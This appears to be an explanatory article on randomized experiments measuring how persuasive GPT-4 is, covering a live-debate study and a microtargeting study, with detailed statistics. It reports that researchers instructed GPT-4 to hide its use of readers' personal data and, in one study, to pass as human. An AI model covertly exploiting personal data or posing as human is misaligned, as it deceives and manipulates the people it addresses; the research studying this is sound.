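# Randomized experiments on persuasion by language models in Nature Human Behaviour and PNAS

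## What a persuasion experiment measures

A persuasion experiment measures how much a message or conversation changes people's opinions. Since 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) have published a series of such experiments in which the persuader is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write and converse. The opinions concern political and social questions, from school uniforms to support for NATO.

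The two best-known papers conflict less than they seem to on whether personal data makes a language model more persuasive, largely because the two teams compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with different things. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human opponents when it had personal data about the participant. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) ran a much larger test with short written messages. They found that messages GPT-4 tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than generic ones it wrote without any information about the reader.

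### Random assignment and comparison groups

People who choose to discuss immigration with a chatbot may differ from people who don't, so a difference in their opinions is weak evidence of the chatbot's effect. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing who talks to the chatbot. A brief from the Scholars Strategy Network, an American association of academics, compares the method to a drug trial in which doctors randomly give patients either the drug or a sugar pill.

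Each participant has two possible opinions at the end of the study, Y(1) with the message and Y(0) without it. The message's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because each person either gets the message or doesn't. But random assignment makes the average opinion of the people who got no message a fair estimate of what the others would have thought without one. The difference between the two group averages therefore estimates the average individual effect, which is the persuasive effect. This works only if people stay in the study. If a message annoys its opponents so much that they close the survey, the average opinion of the remaining readers will be more favorable even if the message changed nobody's mind.

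Experiments measure persuasion relative to a baseline, and they use different ones. Hackenburg and Margetts gave their control group the opinion questions without any message. That baseline suits a campaign that wants to know whether sending a text has any effect, but the measured effect includes any change that comes from spending a minute on the topic. Other researchers had the control group chat with a language model that didn't try to persuade them, which separates the effect of the arguments from the effect of talking to a machine. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* pooled a static control group and an interactive one into a single baseline.

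Salvi and colleagues used a human persuader as the baseline. "Persuasive" means that people moved towards the persuader's position, but "more persuasive than a human" means only that they ended up closer to it than people who faced a human did. Participants in the debate study had to argue for a randomly assigned side, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data they tended to finish more attached to that side than they had been at the start. Those who faced a human therefore moved, on average, away from their opponent's position, so a persuader could do better than the human opponents without winning anybody over. Conversely, a machine-written message may be clearly more persuasive than no message, even though a person could have written one just as good.

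To find out whether personal data makes a model more persuasive, researchers have to directly compare a group that hears arguments from the model with the data and a group that hears arguments from the same model without it. Comparing the model with a human opponent or with no message can't show whether the data helps.

### The units

Most of these studies measure how much people agree with a statement, on a scale from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. A 1 to 5 scale spans four units, so a shift of 0.36 is 9% of the range, or 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Readers need to know the scale to interpret a shift in raw units. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, effects of 0.05 to 0.08 units equal 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but on a 1 to 5 scale 0.05 units would equal only 1.25 percentage points.

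A percentage point can mean one unit on a 0 to 100 opinion scale or one person in a hundred on a yes-or-no question. A five-point shift on an opinion scale may mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot, and it can happen without anyone changing sides. A percentage change, by contrast, is relative to a starting level. Hackenburg and Margetts wrote that one GPT-4 message raised support for a position against stronger digital privacy rights by nearly 50%, while the effects on that issue were between 6 and 8 percentage points.

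Odds ratios are the easiest measure to misread. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. In an invented example, 40% of people in the comparison group agree with a proposal, so the odds of agreement are 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. A persuader who raises those odds by 81% brings them to 0.67 × 1.81 = 1.21, which corresponds to a share of 1.21/(1 + 1.21), or about 55%. A reader who took "81% higher odds" to mean "81% more people" would expect 72%. The gain also depends on the starting share, since the same odds ratio lifts agreement from 10% to 17%, or from 90% to 94%.

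The 81% figure comes from the debate study, whose result could also be given as 64% or 9%, depending on the unit. Salvi and colleagues reported that participants' odds of landing above any given point on the five-point scale after the debate were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with personal data than against a human. They also converted this odds ratio into a win rate, with GPT-4 the more persuasive debater 64.4% of the time, excluding ties (1.812/2.812). A simpler analysis, which they considered less suited to the data, put the advantage at 0.36 points, or 9% of the distance between the ends of the scale.

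Researchers who pool many studies often express effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. Dividing an effect by the standard deviation lets researchers compare results across scales. But the same 5-point shift then counts as larger on a topic where answers bunch together than on one where they scatter.

### Preregistration, intervals and null results

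A researcher who can choose among several outcomes, topics and subgroups can nearly always find some combination in which the persuader seems to work. Preregistration limits that freedom. Researchers file a public, dated record of their hypotheses and analyses before they collect the data, so readers can see any later departures from the plan. Both teams preregistered their studies. Hackenburg and Margetts then departed from their plan in small ways, for instance by adding party, ideology and political knowledge to their statistical models to make the estimates more precise. They reported this change and noted that it didn't change the overall results.

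Every estimate from a sample is also noisy. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its P value is below 0.05, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. The 95% confidence interval around the 81.2% estimate ran from 26.0% to 160.7%, so some advantage over the human debaters is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

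A non-significant result means that the confidence interval includes no effect, but it may also include large effects. The original paper on the debate study reported that GPT-4 with personal data significantly outperformed GPT-4 without it (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that statement in an *Author Correction* because of a calculation error; the correct value was P = 0.07. Personal data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data are compatible both with personalization having no effect and with it more than doubling the odds. The experiment had too few debates to distinguish between these possibilities.

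The direct test of GPT-4 with personal data against GPT-4 without it was inconclusive, so it does not establish that the data made a difference. GPT-4 significantly beat the human debaters with the data but not without it (21.9% higher odds without it, interval −16.2% to +77.3%), but that difference in significance does not show how far apart the two effects are. Recognizing this removes most of the apparent conflict between the two papers, because neither team found a significant advantage for GPT-4 with personal data over GPT-4 without it.

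### What was known before language models

Decades of persuasion experiments by political scientists give a sense of what counts as a large effect. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments from the 2016 US presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, the researchers showed a new sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans either current campaign advertisements or a placebo advertisement for car insurance. They tested 49 campaign advertisements on 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale in the intended direction. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

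Small averages might hide large effects that cancel out, with some viewers won over and others repelled. Coppock and colleagues looked for such variation and found little. Attack advertisements worked about as well as promotional ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to similar degrees, as did people inside and outside the battleground states. There were hints of variation, as Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic advertisements and one of four formal tests rejected the hypothesis that all effects were equal. The other three did not reject it, but the team wrote that "we do not affirm that null". Instead, they estimated how much the true effects varied from experiment to experiment, and got a standard deviation of 0.07 scale points for favorability and 2 percentage points for the vote. This estimate is stronger evidence than a nonsignificant test because it roughly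 limits how large the variation could be.

Their data also show how selective publication can mislead. If journals had published only the significant results on favorability, readers would have seen one large negative effect, one large positive effect (0.43 points, according to the *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*) and two more negative ones, and theorists would have tried to explain what was special about those four weeks. A complete record avoids this problem. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) used such a record, which covered all 146 advertising experiments that American campaigns had run on a single testing platform in 2018 and 2020, with 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents.

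Microtargeting is the tailoring of political messages to individuals or narrow groups. It has no advantage if everyone responds to a given message in the same way, because one message is then best for everyone. Jacobs-Harukawa, in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, contrasted small, uniform advertising effects with the claim that targeted campaigns can swing elections.

Even different responses are not enough. Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, made the point with two hypothetical experiments. A company can send its customers text message A or text message B, and their spending afterwards depends on their income, x, which averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. In the first experiment A yields 22 + 0.5x and B yields 34 − 1.5x. In the second, A yields 17 + 0.5x and B yields 39 − 1.5x. Income changes the response to each message by exactly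 as much in both experiments. The average spending, however, comes out like this:

| | Everyone gets A | Everyone gets B | Each person gets the better message |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 24.5 | 26.5 | 26.9 |
| Second experiment | 19.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 |

In the first experiment, the two lines cross at x = 6, so a fair number of richer customers do better with A, and tailoring gains 0.4. In the second, they cross at x = 11, four standard deviations above the average, so B is best for practically everyone. Tailoring helps only when the best message differs from person to person.

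Shchetkina and Berman traced the possible gain from personalizing messages to three quantities: how much people differ in their response to a given message, how much the messages differ in average effect, and how strongly people's responses to different messages are correlated. If every argument persuades the same people, a campaign learns whom to contact but has no reason to vary what it tells them. In two large field experiments that used behavioral nudges to encourage flu vaccination, personalizing improved on the best single nudge by 4% in one and 18% in the other.

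Ben Tappin and colleagues published the most thorough political test before language models in PNAS in 2023. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they first showed more than 23,000 people video advertisements about either an immigration bill or universal basic income and recorded which ones worked on whom. A machine learning model then used those records to choose an advertisement for each participant in a second phase, which involved more than 5,000 new people. The researchers compared these choices with the best single advertisement, one picked at random, and a control group that got only basic information about the policy.

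Choosing which advertisement to show someone by one attribute, such as party affiliation, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. Using more attributes, up to four, brought no further benefit. The advantage also varied substantially between the two policies, and it shrank in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. The 70% is a relative difference between two persuasive effects, so readers can't tell from it how large the difference was in percentage points of opinion.

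These results are more consistent with those of Coppock and colleagues than they first appear. Coppock's team tested advertisements about presidential candidates in a hard-fought campaign, and limited their conclusion to that setting. Tappin's team tested arguments about policies, where people may differ more in which arguments convince them. The method of targeting also matters. Tappin and colleagues chose among finished advertisements using trial data from thousands of viewers. In the tailored-message study, GPT-4 received a list of the reader's attributes and an instruction to persuade, but had no record of what had worked on similar people.

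## GPT-4 against human opponents in live debate

In the debate study, GPT-4 was also given a short list of attributes and an instruction to persuade, but here the person could argue back. Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 people for 600 short written debates on social and political questions.

### One debate from start to finish

Salvi and colleagues recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and ran the debates between December 2023 and April 2024. Each person could debate only once and received $3.15 for a session that typically lasted 16 minutes. The session began with a survey on gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. These answers were the only personal data in the experiment.

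Every five minutes, the team's online platform randomly assigned an opponent, a topic and a side to each participant who had finished the survey. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. The topic was a question such as "Should students have to wear school uniforms?", and the side was for or against, regardless of what the participant believed.

Before learning which side they would argue, participants had one minute to rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 and to report how much they had already thought about it. They then had four minutes to write an opening argument, three minutes to rebut their opponent's opening and three minutes to write a conclusion, a simplified version of the format used in competitive debating. Afterwards they rated their agreement again and guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI, and the team told them the answer. The team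 had told participants in the instructions that their goal was to be persuasive, not to find out what their opponent was.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the paper, contains GPT-4's instructions in full. The researchers told the model to pretend that it was in an online debate, to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. GPT-4 received the participant's opening before writing its rebuttal, and the participant's rebuttal before writing its conclusion. In the debates with personal data, the prompt also listed the six attributes, with political orientation marked as important. The researchers told GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to find arguments that would convince this particular opponent, and never to mention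 the attributes or reveal that it knew them.

### Twelve conditions and 750 observations

The design had three parts. The opponent was a human or GPT-4, the opponent did or didn't have the participant's personal data, and the topic came from one of three groups that differed in how strongly people felt about them. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions with 50 debates each. If the topic groups are combined, there are 150 debates for each kind of opponent:

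| Participant's opponent | Debates | People | Observations in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human without data | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| Human with data | 150 | 300 | 150 |
| GPT-4 without data | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| GPT-4 with data | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 600 | 900 | 750 |

A debate between two humans without data about each other supplies two observations, since both people faced the same kind of opponent. When one human had data about the other, only the person without the data was in the same position as someone who faced GPT-4 with data, so the team excluded the 150 people who had the data from the analysis. They also adjusted their uncertainty estimates because two people in the same debate influence each other.

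To choose the topics, the team collected 60 propositions that people could discuss without research. They rejected the question of whether the US Senate should keep the filibuster, for instance, as too technical. Sixty Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowd-work site, then rated the propositions. The team dropped the 10 on which the raters agreed most with each other, then the 20 that seemed hardest to debate. They sorted the remaining 30 by how far the raters' answers lay from neutral and split them into three groups of 10, with low, medium and high opinion strength.

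### From answers to a measure of persuasion

Whether agreeing with a proposition means agreeing with the opponent depends on which side the opponent argued. The team therefore recoded the answers so that a higher number always meant an opinion closer to the opponent's side. They kept the answers of participants who argued against the proposition and subtracted the answers of those who argued in favor from 6. For example, if someone assigned to defend school uniforms goes from 4 to 3, the recoded answer rises from 2 to 3, one point towards the opponent. This treats "agree" as the exact mirror image of "disagree", which is a reasonable assumption on a scale with a neutral midpoint.

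Sides were assigned at random, so many participants argued against their own view while their opponent defended it. If such a participant finished the debate more convinced of their original view, their recoded answer went up, and the analysis counted this as persuasion by the opponent. The main result therefore includes both people who changed their minds and people who became more confident in what they already believed.

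A simple average of the recoded answers would assume that the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" is as large as the step from "neutral" to "agree". The team avoided that assumption with an ordinal regression, which uses only the order of the answers. It looks at the four places where one can cut a five-point scale in two: above 1, above 2, above 3 and above 4. With R for the recoded answer after the debate and a for the cut point, the model is

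ln [ P(R > a) / P(R ≤ a) ] = c + s + b

Here c depends on the cut point, s depends on the participant's opinion before the debate, and b depends on the kind of opponent. For a human opponent without data, b is zero. For any other opponent, e^b is the odds ratio relative to that baseline. s can also vary between cut points, but b must be the same at all four, so each kind of opponent has a single odds ratio.

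An invented example shows what an odds ratio of 1.812, the estimate for GPT-4 with data, does to a whole distribution of answers. Suppose a group of people with the same initial opinion debate humans and finish as in the upper row of this table:

| | Above 1 | Above 2 | Above 3 | Above 4 | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a human opponent | 92% | 75% | 25% | 6% | 2.98 |
| After GPT-4 with data | 95% | 84% | 38% | 10% | 3.28 |

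The odds rise by 81.2% in every column, while the shares rise by 3 to 13 percentage points and the average rises by 0.30 points. In the early version, Salvi and colleagues tested whether a single odds ratio fits the real data. They found no significant departure from this assumption for any of the three kinds of opponent, although the result for humans with data was close to significant (P = 0.06).

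### The results

The table shows how each kind of opponent compared with a human who had no data:

| Participant's opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human with data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

Only GPT-4 with data clearly differed from the baseline. In the simpler linear analysis, its advantage was 0.36 points, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.60, which is equivalent to 3 to 15 points on a 0 to 100 scale.

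Dividing the first odds ratio (1.812) by the second (1.219) gives about 1.49, the effect of personal data on GPT-4's persuasiveness. Salvi and colleagues later corrected the P value for this 48.7% gain. They had originally concluded that GPT-4 with personal data "strongly outperforms" GPT-4 without it. They now caution against attributing GPT-4's advantage over humans to personalization alone, because its general persuasive ability may account for part of that advantage.

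The experiment had 150 debates in each of the two GPT-4 conditions. It would have needed about 350 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 48.7%, by a rough calculation from the width of the published interval. The team did not calculate a sample size in advance and noted only that their sample size was similar to those of earlier studies.

One claim about personalization remained after the correction, namely that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. The evidence for it is weaker than the first table row suggests, because that row compares GPT-4 with data to humans without data, while the claim is about who gained more from having the data. GPT-4's odds rose by 48.7% with the data and the humans' fell by 15.7%, so the ratio between the two changes is 1.487/0.843, or 1.76. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly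 1.0 to 3.1 for this ratio. This evidence is borderline, about as strong as the evidence that the data helped GPT-4 at all.

The 64.4% win rate follows from the odds ratio in a few steps. Take two participants with the same initial opinion, one of whom debated GPT-4 with data and the other a human, and choose one cut point on the scale. Let p be the chance that the first finishes above it and q the chance that the second does. The chance that only the first finishes above the cut is p(1 − q), and the chance that only the second does is q(1 − p). Dividing one by the other gives

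p(1 − q) / q(1 − p) = [p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)]

which is the odds ratio, 1.812. So when exactly one of the two finishes above the cut, it is the person who debated GPT-4 in 1.812 out of every 2.812 cases, or 64.4%.

This leaves out every pair where both people finish on the same side of the cut. It is also exact only for a single cut, while the real scale has four, and it assumes the same odds ratio at each. In the invented example above, the person who debated GPT-4 finishes closer to the opponent's side in 43% of pairs and further away in 26%, and the two give the same answer in 31%. Without the ties, the first figure rises to 62%, so the approximation is reasonably close. Statisticians more often count a tie as half a win, in which case an odds ratio of 1.812 corresponds to about 60%, by a formula in *Equivalence of Wilcoxon Statistic and Proportional Odds Model* (Harrell, 2022).

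These percentages come from comparing people in different debates. Nobody judged the debates, so none of the percentages is the share that GPT-4 won.

### Opinions that hardened

The early version of the paper covered 820 of the eventual 900 participants. In that version, participants who debated a human without data moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's position and towards the side they had to defend. Those who debated GPT-4 with data moved an average of 0.14 points towards GPT-4's position.

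The gap between −0.22 and +0.14 is 0.36, the same as the linear estimate in the published paper. About three fifths of this advantage for GPT-4 with data therefore comes from people hardening their views when they debated humans. The remaining 0.14 points are less certain. Individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.18 among 150 people, so the 95% interval for their average runs from about −0.05 to 0.33, which includes zero. By the same rough method, the interval for the plain human debates runs from about −0.36 to −0.08. The evidence is fairly clear that people who argued with other people hardened their views, but not that people who argued with GPT-4 moved toward its side.

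Salvi and colleagues suspected that participants had partly persuaded themselves, since everyone wrote an opening argument for their assigned side before reading anything from their opponent. Earlier research had also found that expressing an opinion can strengthen it. But because all the groups wrote openings, self-persuasion alone can't explain why their final opinions differed. The more natural reading is that GPT-4's replies offset the self-persuasion and the human replies did not. To measure self-persuasion, the team would have needed participants who wrote an argument and got no reply, or who answered the question twice without debating.

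### Topics and prior opinions

GPT-4 with data had a significant advantage on topics with low and medium opinion strength. On high-strength topics the estimated advantage was still +64.2%, but the interval ran from −14.7% to +216.1% (P = 0.14). This doesn't show that strong opinions protect people from GPT-4, because each topic group supplied only a third of the observations and the interval includes the overall estimate of 81.2%. In the analysis Salvi and colleagues had originally planned, which left out the humans who had data, the advantage was significant in all three groups.

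The topic groups also correlated very poorly with the strength of opinion measured among the debaters, as the team acknowledged in the early version. Abortion and the death penalty were in the low-strength group, while school uniforms were in the high-strength group. The topics had been sorted by how extreme a small group of other people's answers were, which is not the same as how much those people cared or how hard they would have been to persuade.

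Salvi and colleagues also analyzed which participants changed their answer in either direction. People who started with a moderate opinion, a 2 or a 4 on the 1-to-5 scale, had 73.3% higher odds of changing it than people who started out neutral. People with extreme opinions were about as likely to change as neutral ones, though someone who starts at 1 or 5 can only move one way. Answers changed less often on topics the raters had said they knew a lot about.

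Party was the only demographic characteristic that made a significant difference. Republicans had 60% higher odds than Democrats of finishing closer to their opponent's side (interval 6% to 141%). This applied to opponents in general, not to GPT-4 in particular. With more than twenty demographic comparisons, one result with a P value of 0.02 could well be due to chance. Adjusting for demographics hardly changed the estimates for the different kinds of opponent, as expected with random assignment.

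### How GPT-4 argued, and who noticed

Salvi and colleagues compared the arguments using text-analysis software that counts words from psychological and grammatical categories. GPT-4's texts contained more markers of logical and analytical thinking and relied more on facts. The humans told more stories, appealed more often to what they had in common with their opponent, and expressed more support and trust. They also wrote longer texts that were easier to read, and used "I" and "you" more. Some of these differences come directly from the prompt, which told GPT-4 to write one or two sentences and not to address its opponent. The team didn't vary the style of GPT-4's arguments, so they couldn't measure whether its dry, compressed style contributed to its success.

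GPT-4's texts looked much the same with and without personal data. The team proposed that the data changed which issues GPT-4 raised, not how it wrote about them. This was meant to explain why the data had made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, a finding the team has since withdrawn. The idea may still be right, because software that counts pronouns and emotional words would not detect a switch from, say, an economic argument to one about personal freedom. But the texts would also look similar if the data had made little difference.

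About three in four participants who debated GPT-4 correctly identified it as an AI. Of those who debated a human, 52.0% correctly identified their opponent as human, which is no better than chance.

Participants who believed their opponent was an AI agreed with it more, whether or not they were right. Their odds of finishing closer to the opponent's side were 37.4% higher (interval 3.0% to 83.3%). Participants who debated a human moved away from that person's side by an average of 0.29 points if they recognized their opponent as human and 0.10 points if they suspected an AI. Participants who debated GPT-4 moved 0.08 points towards its side if they recognized it as an AI and didn't move if they took it for a human.

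The team stressed that this is a correlation and suggested that the cause could run in either direction. People may concede more readily when they think they aren't losing to a human, or they may have been persuaded by unusually good arguments and concluded from the quality of the writing that a machine was responsible. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because participants made their guesses after the debate. The team also checked whether these beliefs could account for GPT-4's success. When they included the guesses in the statistical model, the advantage of GPT-4 with data over humans fell only from 81.2% to 70.2% (interval 17.8% to 146.0%). The check is imperfect because the arguments may have influenced the guesses, but the advantage should have shrunk more if it came mainly from leniency towards machines.

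Assigning the belief at random is a cleaner way to study its effect. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", which many took to mean a human. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 percentage points on average, and it fell in both groups. That counts somewhat against the leniency explanation. But the explanation depends on the embarrassment of losing to a person, and these participants weren't competing with their partner.

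### Objections and the team's checks

The human opponents had to argue for sides they hadn't chosen, and people may argue badly for something they don't believe. GPT-4 doesn't have this problem, so part of its advantage could come from the debate format. Salvi and colleagues added the opponents' own opinions to the statistical model and found no significant relationship with persuasion (P = 0.22). They also repeated the main analysis with only those opponents who happened to be defending their real view. The advantage of GPT-4 with data rose to 122.8% (interval 6.2% to 367.3%), whereas it should have dropped if insincere human arguments had produced the result. But this sample is too small to show whether the advantage is modest or very large, and Salvi and colleagues called for new experiments that match people who really disagree.

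Time pressure is harder to dismiss, and the team had no check for it. Three or four minutes is little time for a person to read an argument, think of a reply and type it, while a language model needs seconds. Humans with personal data had even less time because they also had to study their opponent's profile. Their 15.7% lower odds than humans without data are weak evidence about what a person could do with such information and an afternoon to prepare. The result is relevant to quick online exchanges, where people rarely prepare.

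The human debaters were also ordinary crowd workers paid for completing a debate. The team recommended tests against competitive debaters, campaigners and other professionals. Stronger opposition can make a difference. In *This House Debates AI*, a different language model won only 51.2% of its debates against experienced human debaters, although independent raters chose the winners in that study. The participants also differed from the American public as an audience, with only 4.8% aged 65 or older.

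Some crowd workers use language models to write their answers, which could have put model-written arguments into the debates between humans. The team prohibited this, read every debate, and threw out 20 in which a participant had clearly used a language model or copied text. They threw out another 13 for empty, nonsensical or incomplete answers, and had other people redo the debates. Any cheating they missed would probably have made the human side's arguments more like GPT-4's and so reduced GPT-4's measured advantage.

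The debates were anonymous and followed fixed stages, and participants knew they were in a study. Salvi and colleagues described the experiment as a proof of concept, not a realistic estimate of how persuasive language models are on social media. They last measured opinions right after the debate, so the results don't show how long the changes lasted.

The published design differs from the one the team preregistered in December 2023. They had planned a 3 × 3 experiment with three kinds of opponent (humans without data, GPT-4 without data and GPT-4 with data) and three levels of topic strength. The plan was to add humans with data on some of the topics only if resources allowed. They ran that condition in full and redescribed the experiment as 2 × 2 × 3. The change is unlikely to have affected the main conclusion, because the added group produced no significant finding and the planned 3 ×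 3 analysis gave the same result.

The team released the early version in March 2024, before they had finished collecting data. The 40 missing debates were all in the added condition, so the debates for the main comparison were already complete. The estimate for GPT-4 with data changed only slightly between the two versions, from 81.7% to 81.2%.

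## GPT-4 political messages tailored to individuals

The debate study was too small to settle whether personal data makes GPT-4 more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts tested the same question with far more people, collecting opinions from 8,587 Americans on four political issues. Their treatment was also simpler than a debate, since each participant read one message and couldn't reply.

Political microtargeting was controversial before campaigns had language models. For the 2016 US presidential election, the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements. But people still had to write every version, which limited how finely a campaign could divide its audience. A language model connected to a voter database could write a new text for each voter. *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* (Hackenburg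 and Margetts, 2024) describes how a 28-year-old non-religious liberal woman with a college degree and a 61-year-old religious conservative man with only a high school education would get very different messages.

### How GPT-4 wrote the messages

The participants were adults on Prolific who lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language. The sample was balanced by sex but leaned liberal and Democratic. Participants first reported seven demographic attributes (age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation and location) and three political ones (party, ideology and political engagement). Hackenburg and Margetts chose attributes that earlier microtargeting research had used and that a campaign could find in a voter database.

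Their web application then inserted some of these answers into a prompt and sent it to GPT-4, which wrote the message in real time. The prompt listed the attributes of a "Person X" and asked for an argument of around 200 words that would persuade this person of a particular position. Standing instructions described GPT-4 as an expert in political persuasion and microtargeting and told it to choose its arguments, tone and style to suit the individual. They also told it never to mention the attributes directly and to try to pass as human. The team wanted to measure the largest effect they could get, and earlier research had found that people think less of a message when they notice that it targets them or that an AI wrote it.

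Each participant was randomly assigned one of four issues: digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO or renewable energy. GPT-4 always argued for the same side of a given issue. On digital privacy, for instance, it argued against stronger privacy rights. After reading the message, participants answered five questions that measured their support for the position. The effects below are differences in average support, in percentage points.

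### The four groups

The team randomly divided the participants into four groups of very different sizes. The numbers of people in this table are approximate, since they come from multiplying the assignment probabilities by the final sample:

| Group | Share | People | What GPT-4 knew about the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 10% | 860 | – |
| Generic message | 16% | 1,370 | Nothing |
| Tailored to false attributes | 10% | 860 | 1 to 9 attributes that were wrong |
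| Tailored to true attributes | 64% | 5,500 | 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 attributes that were right |

The last group is so large because the team divided it further into five equal subgroups of about 1,100 people each, which differed in how many attributes GPT-4 received.

The generic text that Hackenburg and Margetts called the "best message" was GPT-4's attempt at an argument that would persuade anyone. It hadn't outperformed other messages in a trial. In Tappin and colleagues' study of video advertisements, by contrast, the best single advertisement was the one that had performed best in an earlier round of testing.

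The false-attribute group received messages that GPT-4 had tailored to somebody else. A retired Republican man, for example, might get an argument written for a young Democratic woman. This group is necessary because GPT-4 wrote the generic messages under shorter instructions that didn't mention microtargeting, and that difference alone might make a message better or worse. The messages tailored to true and false attributes came from identical instructions, so a difference in their effects must come from whether the attributes fit the reader.

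A campaign deciding whether to use its voter data would care most about the comparison between true tailoring and the generic message. The comparison between true and false tailoring is a better test of whether GPT-4 can use the data at all.

### Results by issue

The table shows how far each kind of message moved average support compared with no message. The P values test true tailoring against each of the alternatives:

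| Issue | True attributes | Generic | False attributes | P, true vs. generic | P, true vs. false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 | 0.171 | 0.997 |
| China sanctions | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 | below 0.001 | 0.082 |
| NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 | below 0.042 | below 0.001 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 | 0.547 | 0.818 |
| All four | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 | 0.226 | 0.152 |

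Tailoring made no significant difference overall, but the results varied by issue. On sanctions against China and on NATO, the tailored messages were significantly less persuasive than the generic ones, by about 40% and 33%. The China result remains significant after correcting for multiple tests, but the NATO result could be a chance finding. The effect of up to 12 points that Hackenburg and Margetts reported in their abstract came from the generic message about China.

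Digital privacy was the only issue on which true tailoring had a higher estimate than the generic message, by 1.65 points. Messages in the false-attribute group, which were written for the wrong person, did exactly as well, so the gap is either noise or an effect of the longer instructions, not a benefit of knowing the reader.

The clearest evidence that GPT-4 used the personal data came from the messages about NATO. Compared with no message, one tailored to the reader's real attributes raised support by 5.62 points, while one tailored to false attributes raised it by only 0.96. GPT-4 had the same instructions for both, so readers must have responded to how well the argument fitted them. An untailored GPT-4 message, however, raised support more than either.

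On renewable energy, no message had a significant effect. Support was extremely high from the start, so there was little room to raise it, and the remaining doubters are presumably hard to convince. The results on this issue therefore can't show whether tailoring works, because there was hardly any persuasion for tailoring to improve.

It also lowers the overall averages. Hackenburg and Margetts pooled the issues with a precision-weighted mean, which gives more weight to issues with less noisy estimates. A plain average of the other three issues is 7.0 points for true tailoring, 8.9 for the generic message and 4.4 for false tailoring, which leaves the order of the message types unchanged.

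The "nearly 50%" increase in support on digital privacy is that large because support was low to begin with. A rise of 8 points is close to 50% only if support started at about 16 or 17 points out of 100. It would then have ended at about 25, so the typical reader still disagreed with GPT-4 after reading the message.

### What the null result excludes

The published figures allow a rough calculation of how large a benefit from tailoring the experiment could have missed. The pooled difference between true tailoring and the generic message is 4.83 − 6.20 = −1.37 points. A P value of 0.226 means that this difference lies about 1.21 standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. That gives

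standard error = 1.37 / 1.21 = 1.13

95% interval = −1.37 ± 1.96 × 1.13, or about −3.6 to +0.85 points

The data are therefore compatible with tailoring having reduced the generic message's effect by more than half, made no difference, or added up to 0.85 points, which would make the message about 14% more effective. They are hard to reconcile with a large benefit. Tappin and colleagues found an advantage of at most 70% for targeted advertisements, which here would have meant a gain of about 4.3 points.

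The results for the individual issues suggest that even this interval may be too wide. Their P values imply standard errors of about 1.1 points for renewable energy, 1.2 for digital privacy, 1.35 for NATO and at most 1.4 for China. Pooling the four differences directly, again with more weight on the precise ones, gives nearly the same average loss but a standard error of about 0.6 and an interval from roughly −2.5 to zero. By this calculation, the tailored messages probably did slightly worse than the generic one on these four issues.

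One possible reason for the discrepancy is that both pooled effects use the same control group. If people in that group were unusually supportive, both effects would be too small by the same amount, and the difference between them wouldn't change. A calculation that treats the two effects as independent still includes that error. But the wider interval may be the better guide to other issues. The difference ranged from a gain of 1.65 points on digital privacy to a loss of 4.65 on China, so the effect of tailoring on a fifth issue would be hard to predict.

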